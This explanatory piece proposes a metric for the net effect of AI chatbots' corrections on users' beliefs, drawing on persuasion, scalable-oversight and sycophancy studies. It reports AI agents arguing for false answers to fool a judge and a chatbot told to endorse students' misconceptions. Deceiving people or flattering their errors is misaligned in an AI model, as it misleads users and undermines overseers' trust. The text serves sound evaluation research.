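### The net number of beliefs improved

Suppose users make *W* wrong claims and *R* right ones. The AI system corrects a share *s* of the wrong claims and disputes a share *f* of the right ones, which is its false challenge rate. After a sound correction, a share *p₁* of users adopt the right answer. After a mistaken one, a share *p₂* give up the right answer they had. The net number of beliefs improved is helpful reversals minus harmful ones:

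*N = W × s × p₁ − R × f × p₂*

If sound and mistaken corrections persuade equally well, *p₁* and *p₂* are the same number, *p*, and the formula becomes

*N = p × (W × s − R × f)*

The part in brackets is the number of sound corrections minus the number of mistaken ones. Since *p* can't be negative, persuasiveness can change the size of the result but not its sign. A system that makes more mistaken corrections than sound ones does more harm as it becomes more persuasive.

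Here is an invented example with 300 wrong claims and 700 right ones.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims it corrects | 80%, or 240 | 90%, or 270 |
| Right claims it disputes | 10%, or 70 | 40%, or 280 |
| Disputed users it persuades | 60% | 80% |
| Right beliefs gained | 144 | 216 |
| Right beliefs lost | 42 | 224 |
| Net number improved | +102 | −8 |

B would score higher than A on tests of persuasion and of pushback against false claims. But users who started with 700 correct beliefs would have 802 after talking to A and 692 after talking to B. If B persuaded every user it disagreed with, the net loss would grow from eight correct beliefs to ten.

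B breaks even when its mistaken corrections equal its 270 sound ones, which happens at a false challenge rate of about 39% (270/700). Its actual rate is only slightly higher, so a real experiment of this size couldn't show that B was harmful. If we treat the 1,000 claims as independent, a 95% confidence interval for B's result would run from about −37 to +21. A's would run from about +81 to +123, so the difference between the assistants would be clear.

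The result also depends on how often users are wrong. If users made 100 wrong claims and 900 right ones, A would correct 48 wrong beliefs but talk users out of 54 right ones. A does more good than harm only if more than 11% of users' claims are wrong, and B only if more than 31% are.

The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues produced the same pattern with real participants. Adding partial verdicts and explanations to GPT-5.1's combined verdict raised the share who followed right verdicts from 67.8% to 77.4%, but lowered the share who rejected wrong ones from 43.8% to 35.4%. Overall accuracy still rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, because the AI was right 75% of the time. If the AI had been right half the time and participants had followed and rejected its verdicts at the same rates, accuracy would have barely changed, from 55.8% to 56.4%. If it had been right less than about 47% of the time,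 the fuller advice would have lowered accuracy.

### Published measures that come close

The formula breaks down a familiar quantity, the change in people's accuracy after they receive AI advice. About five of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed measured the effect of AI on accuracy. Their review also describes a scheme by Cabitza and colleagues that separates helpful reversals from harmful ones. Subtracting the harmful reversals from the helpful ones gives *N*. The formula also includes the AI system's error rates, which show whether a bad result comes from too many mistaken corrections or from users who can't recognise them.

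The closest published framework comes from research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, have an AI agent argue for one answer to a question while a judge estimates how likely that answer is to be right. Their agent score difference is

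*log(p_true) − log(p_false)*

where *p_true* is the judge's probability for the true answer after the agent has argued for it, and *p_false* is the judge's probability for the false answer after the agent has argued for that. If the judge believes a truthful agent with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. A score of zero means that lying works as well as telling the truth.

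A second measure, the expected judge score, combines correctness with persuasiveness by averaging the judge's accuracy after true and false arguments, weighted by how likely the agent is to make each. Subtracting the judge's unaided accuracy would give something close to *N* per question. But Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues derived the weights from an assumption about how agents respond to rewards, whereas a test of a chatbot would use its observed error rates. Their judge was a model, GPT-4o-mini, answering 100 school mathematics problems, so the results don't show how people would respond.

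Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also raise a problem that applies to *N*. Current models usually choose the right answer, so a judge who believed everything the agent claimed would be very accurate despite being unable to catch a lie. A chatbot that is usually right could likewise have an excellent net score while its users accept every mistake. Publishing *p₁* and *p₂* beside the net score would reveal this.

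### A protocol for testing corrections

A full test needs two parts. In the first, researchers give the AI system true and false claims without telling it what to argue, and measure how often it disputes each kind. In the second, people who believe those claims discuss them with the system, and researchers record who changes their mind.

**Matched pairs of claims** keep a system from scoring well by reacting to a topic or a style of writing. In *Euston*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) paired mathematical statements from research papers with corrupted versions that differed as little as possible. They trained a small model, also called Euston, on 3,026 pairs and tested it on 200 others. The model gave the two statements different verdicts in 41% of the test pairs, and the verdicts were the right way round in 84.1% of those. It therefore judged both statements correctly in about a third of the pairs,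 whereas a model that disputed everything would do so in none.

The same work shows how misleading a test can be when every statement in it is false. Training appeared to raise the model's success rate at disproving 61 corrupted statements from 40.4% to 86.9%. On the matched pairs, Euston rejected about 79% of the false statements, but it also rejected 51.5% of the true ones, up from 38.5% before training. Part of its improvement came from nearly always giving a verdict, whereas the original model had failed to give one for 38% of the statements.

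Researchers can't assign beliefs to people, so they have to ask for an answer before and after the conversation. If the question has two options, they can compare users who start out right with users who start out wrong about the same fact. In the fourth experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the final question was equally likely to be one the participant had answered correctly or incorrectly. Initial confidence averaged 90%. This design is a good model for comparing sound and mistaken corrections because it reduces the risk that one group was less sure of its answers. A full test would also include a control group that answers twice without AI.

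The share of users persuaded must be calculated only among those whom the AI disputed. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports that participants switched to the AI's opposing position in 21.0% of cases and did not change their belief in 22.1%. These percentages seem to count cases in which the AI agreed with the participant from the start. If so, the 21.0% understates how persuasive a correction is.

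A good system will make few mistaken corrections. With a false challenge rate of 2%, it would wrongly challenge only 14 of 700 correct claims, too few to estimate *p₂*. Researchers could collect more mistaken corrections from a larger set of claims, show them to people more often than they would normally occur, and use the system's actual error rate to calculate *N*. Using the system's own mistakes would also mean that researchers don't have to plant falsehoods.

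Researchers need **verified answers** because a wrong answer key causes a sound correction to be scored as mistaken, as with the statement about black boxes in the GPT-3 study. Mishra and colleagues had three independent car experts judge the prices without seeing the AI's verdicts or the website's own price ratings. Where experts disagree, researchers should drop the item or score it separately.

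**Realistic base rates** of error can reverse the conclusion. Cheng and colleagues estimate that if 1% of the statements in a body of research were wrong, only about 1.5% of Euston's objections would be right. If people found all its objections equally convincing, Euston would do net good only where at least about 39% of the statements were wrong. Developers could estimate how often users are wrong from a sample of real conversations, after removing personal details. They should also publish the break-even rate, because users of a medical chatbot and users of a homework helper will make mistakes at different rates.

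Evaluators also need to report **separate results for each combination** of right or wrong user and right or wrong reply. *FIGS* (2026) criticises an earlier sycophancy test, SycEval, for combining opposite outcomes. SycEval challenges a model's answer and counts any change in correctness towards its overall sycophancy rate, including a change from wrong to right after a valid objection. It also publishes the two directions separately, but anyone who reads only the total can't distinguish between a model that learns from users and one that gives in to them.

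*Beyond Detection* (2025) took the better approach of measuring persuasiveness separately for right and wrong verdicts. It tested how people responded to ED2D, a fact-checking system based on debate between AI agents. When ED2D labelled true claims false, its explanations made people believe those claims less and judge them less accurately. An explanation from the fact-checking site Snopes helped people keep a more accurate view. An average across all verdicts could have hidden both results.

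Finally, researchers need **a delayed measurement**, perhaps a month later, because the effects of some corrections last and others fade. The shares still persuaded then can replace *p₁* and *p₂* in the formula. A system with a poor immediate score could still do good if people look up the facts and recover from its mistaken corrections while keeping what they learned from sound ones. The delay would leave some participants misinformed, which is an ethical problem, but researchers could limit the study to harmless facts and correct everyone at the end.

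### Whether two separate scores would do

Readers can't calculate the net effect of a system's corrections from a correctness score and a persuasion score alone. They also need to know how many of the accepted corrections were sound. Assistant A made 240 sound corrections and 70 mistaken ones, and users accepted 186 in total. If they accepted 168 sound corrections and 18 mistaken ones, the net gain is 150. If they accepted 132 and 54, it is 78. The correctness score and the overall persuasion rate of 60% are the same in both cases.

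*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that studies have often measured people's acceptance of good advice and their rejection of bad advice separately, although appropriate reliance requires both. Separate scores also make it easier for a developer to improve one at the expense of the other, a trade-off that Hackenburg and colleagues found with some of their persuasion methods.

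*N* should be published alongside the other numbers because very different results can produce the same net score. A chatbot that disputes nobody scores zero, and so does one that leads 200 people to a correct belief and leads 200 others to abandon one.

### Claims with no agreed answer

The formula applies only to claims that researchers can verify, which excludes many things people discuss with chatbots, including predictions, moral questions and political preferences. In the study of Grok and Perplexity on X, even professional fact-checkers often disagreed about the posts.

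Researchers can reasonably leave out disputed claims if they publish how many they removed. Giving those claims a "right" answer just to include them in the score would be worse. But the remaining claims will tend to be easier, so the system's false challenge rate may look lower than it is in ordinary use. Disputed claims need a different test, such as checking whether the system acknowledges the disagreement or presents one side as settled.

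### Whether people resist mistaken corrections

The claim that persuasiveness can't change the sign of the net effect depends on sound and mistaken corrections being equally persuasive. If people are better at resisting mistaken ones, an assistant that makes more mistaken corrections than sound ones can still do net good. Assistant B makes 270 sound corrections and 280 mistaken ones, so it would do net good if its sound corrections were just 4% more persuasive than its mistaken ones.

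Some evidence suggests such an advantage exists. In the experiment with equally confident participants, GPT-5 persuaded 78% of those who had been wrong and 63% of those who had been right. At these rates, B would produce a net gain of 34 correct beliefs instead of a net loss of eight, though A would still do far better, with a net gain of 143. The difference between the two rates narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.060). Participants also saw the correct answer after each earlier conversation, which chatbot users usually don't.

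The truth advantage disappeared in the first GPT-4.5 experiment, where participants were unsure of their answers. With that experiment's rates, B would lose about 24 beliefs. The size of the advantage therefore has to be measured for the kind of claim and user in question.

Human advisers persuaded 26% of their partners when they argued for a false answer they had rejected themselves, and 43% when they argued for a false answer they had originally chosen. A chatbot that makes an accidental error may be more like the second case, because its instructions don't conflict with its best information. If so, experiments that instruct a model to defend a known falsehood could overstate people's resistance to ordinary mistakes. This is speculative, because not believing a claim may weaken people's arguments for it in ways that don't apply to AI systems.

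### Errors with different costs

Counting beliefs gives each one the same weight. Correcting a film date helps a user very little, while persuading someone that two medicines are safe together, when they rightly believed otherwise, could kill them. The formula can include this if researchers multiply each gain and loss by its importance. Suppose that losing a right belief costs *k* times as much as gaining one is worth. Assistant A's result is then

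*144 − 42k*

A does net good only if *k* is below about 3.4. Researchers should choose the weights before they see the results, preferably with people who know the subject, because otherwise a developer could choose the weights that make its product look best.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) already scores decisions by their payoffs and compares people's results with those of a perfectly rational decision-maker facing the same task. It also separates two kinds of loss: following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and failing to distinguish the cases in which its advice is good. The distinction is useful for corrections because the two losses need different remedies. A general warning might make people follow the AI less often, but it wouldn't help them recognise which corrections are mistaken.

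### Whether fear of mistakes would silence good corrections

If developers are criticized for every false challenge, they might train chatbots to stop disputing users. The net score gives them no reason to do this, because a chatbot that never disputes anyone scores zero, which is better than B but 102 points worse than A. Limiting only the false challenge rate would be riskier, because such a chatbot would always meet the limit.

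*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) shows, in a small experiment, what users can lose when a chatbot goes along with their mistakes. The researchers asked 24 undergraduates with basic knowledge of machine learning to repair two faulty prediction models, each with four planted errors, such as unbalanced data. Every student used a sycophantic chatbot for one model and a more corrective one for the other, in varying order, with 10 to 15 minutes per task.

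Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. Another model, which had the solutions, identified the student's misconceptions and passed them on. The sycophantic chatbot had instructions to support the student's beliefs whether or not they were right. The corrective one had no extra instructions and tended to correct the misconceptions it received.

With the corrective chatbot, students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in F1, a measure of how well the repaired models classified new data. With the sycophantic one, they achieved 5%, not significantly different from no improvement. The researchers coded about 47% of students' work with the sycophantic chatbot as following unhelpful advice, compared with 3% with the corrective one.

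The students also rated 12 statements about each task, half of them true, before and after using the chatbot, from −100 for certainly false to +100 for certainly true. The corrective chatbot moved their ratings toward the truth, particularly where they had started out wrong, and the sycophantic one did not. But the number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly between the two. A test that counted only reversals could have missed much of the benefit, which is a good reason to record confidence as well.

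The experiment can't show that frequent correction is safe. The corrective chatbot received misconceptions identified with the help of the answers, an advantage an ordinary chatbot lacks. The researchers also encouraged students to state their own theories, which gave both chatbots more mistakes to respond to. The sycophantic chatbot actively supported wrong ideas, so a chatbot that simply didn't correct them might do less harm.

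Users may not notice that they are missing corrections. Seventeen of the 24 students (71%) did not detect the difference in sycophancy, and they rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable. One student rejected a valid correction about overfitting, in which a model fits its training data too closely, and later rated the corrective chatbot low on reliability because of it. User ratings would therefore probably not reveal the harm. To detect it, testers would have to count how often the chatbot endorses wrong claims and measure whether users become more certain of them, since *N* does not distinguish an endorsement from a neutral reply.
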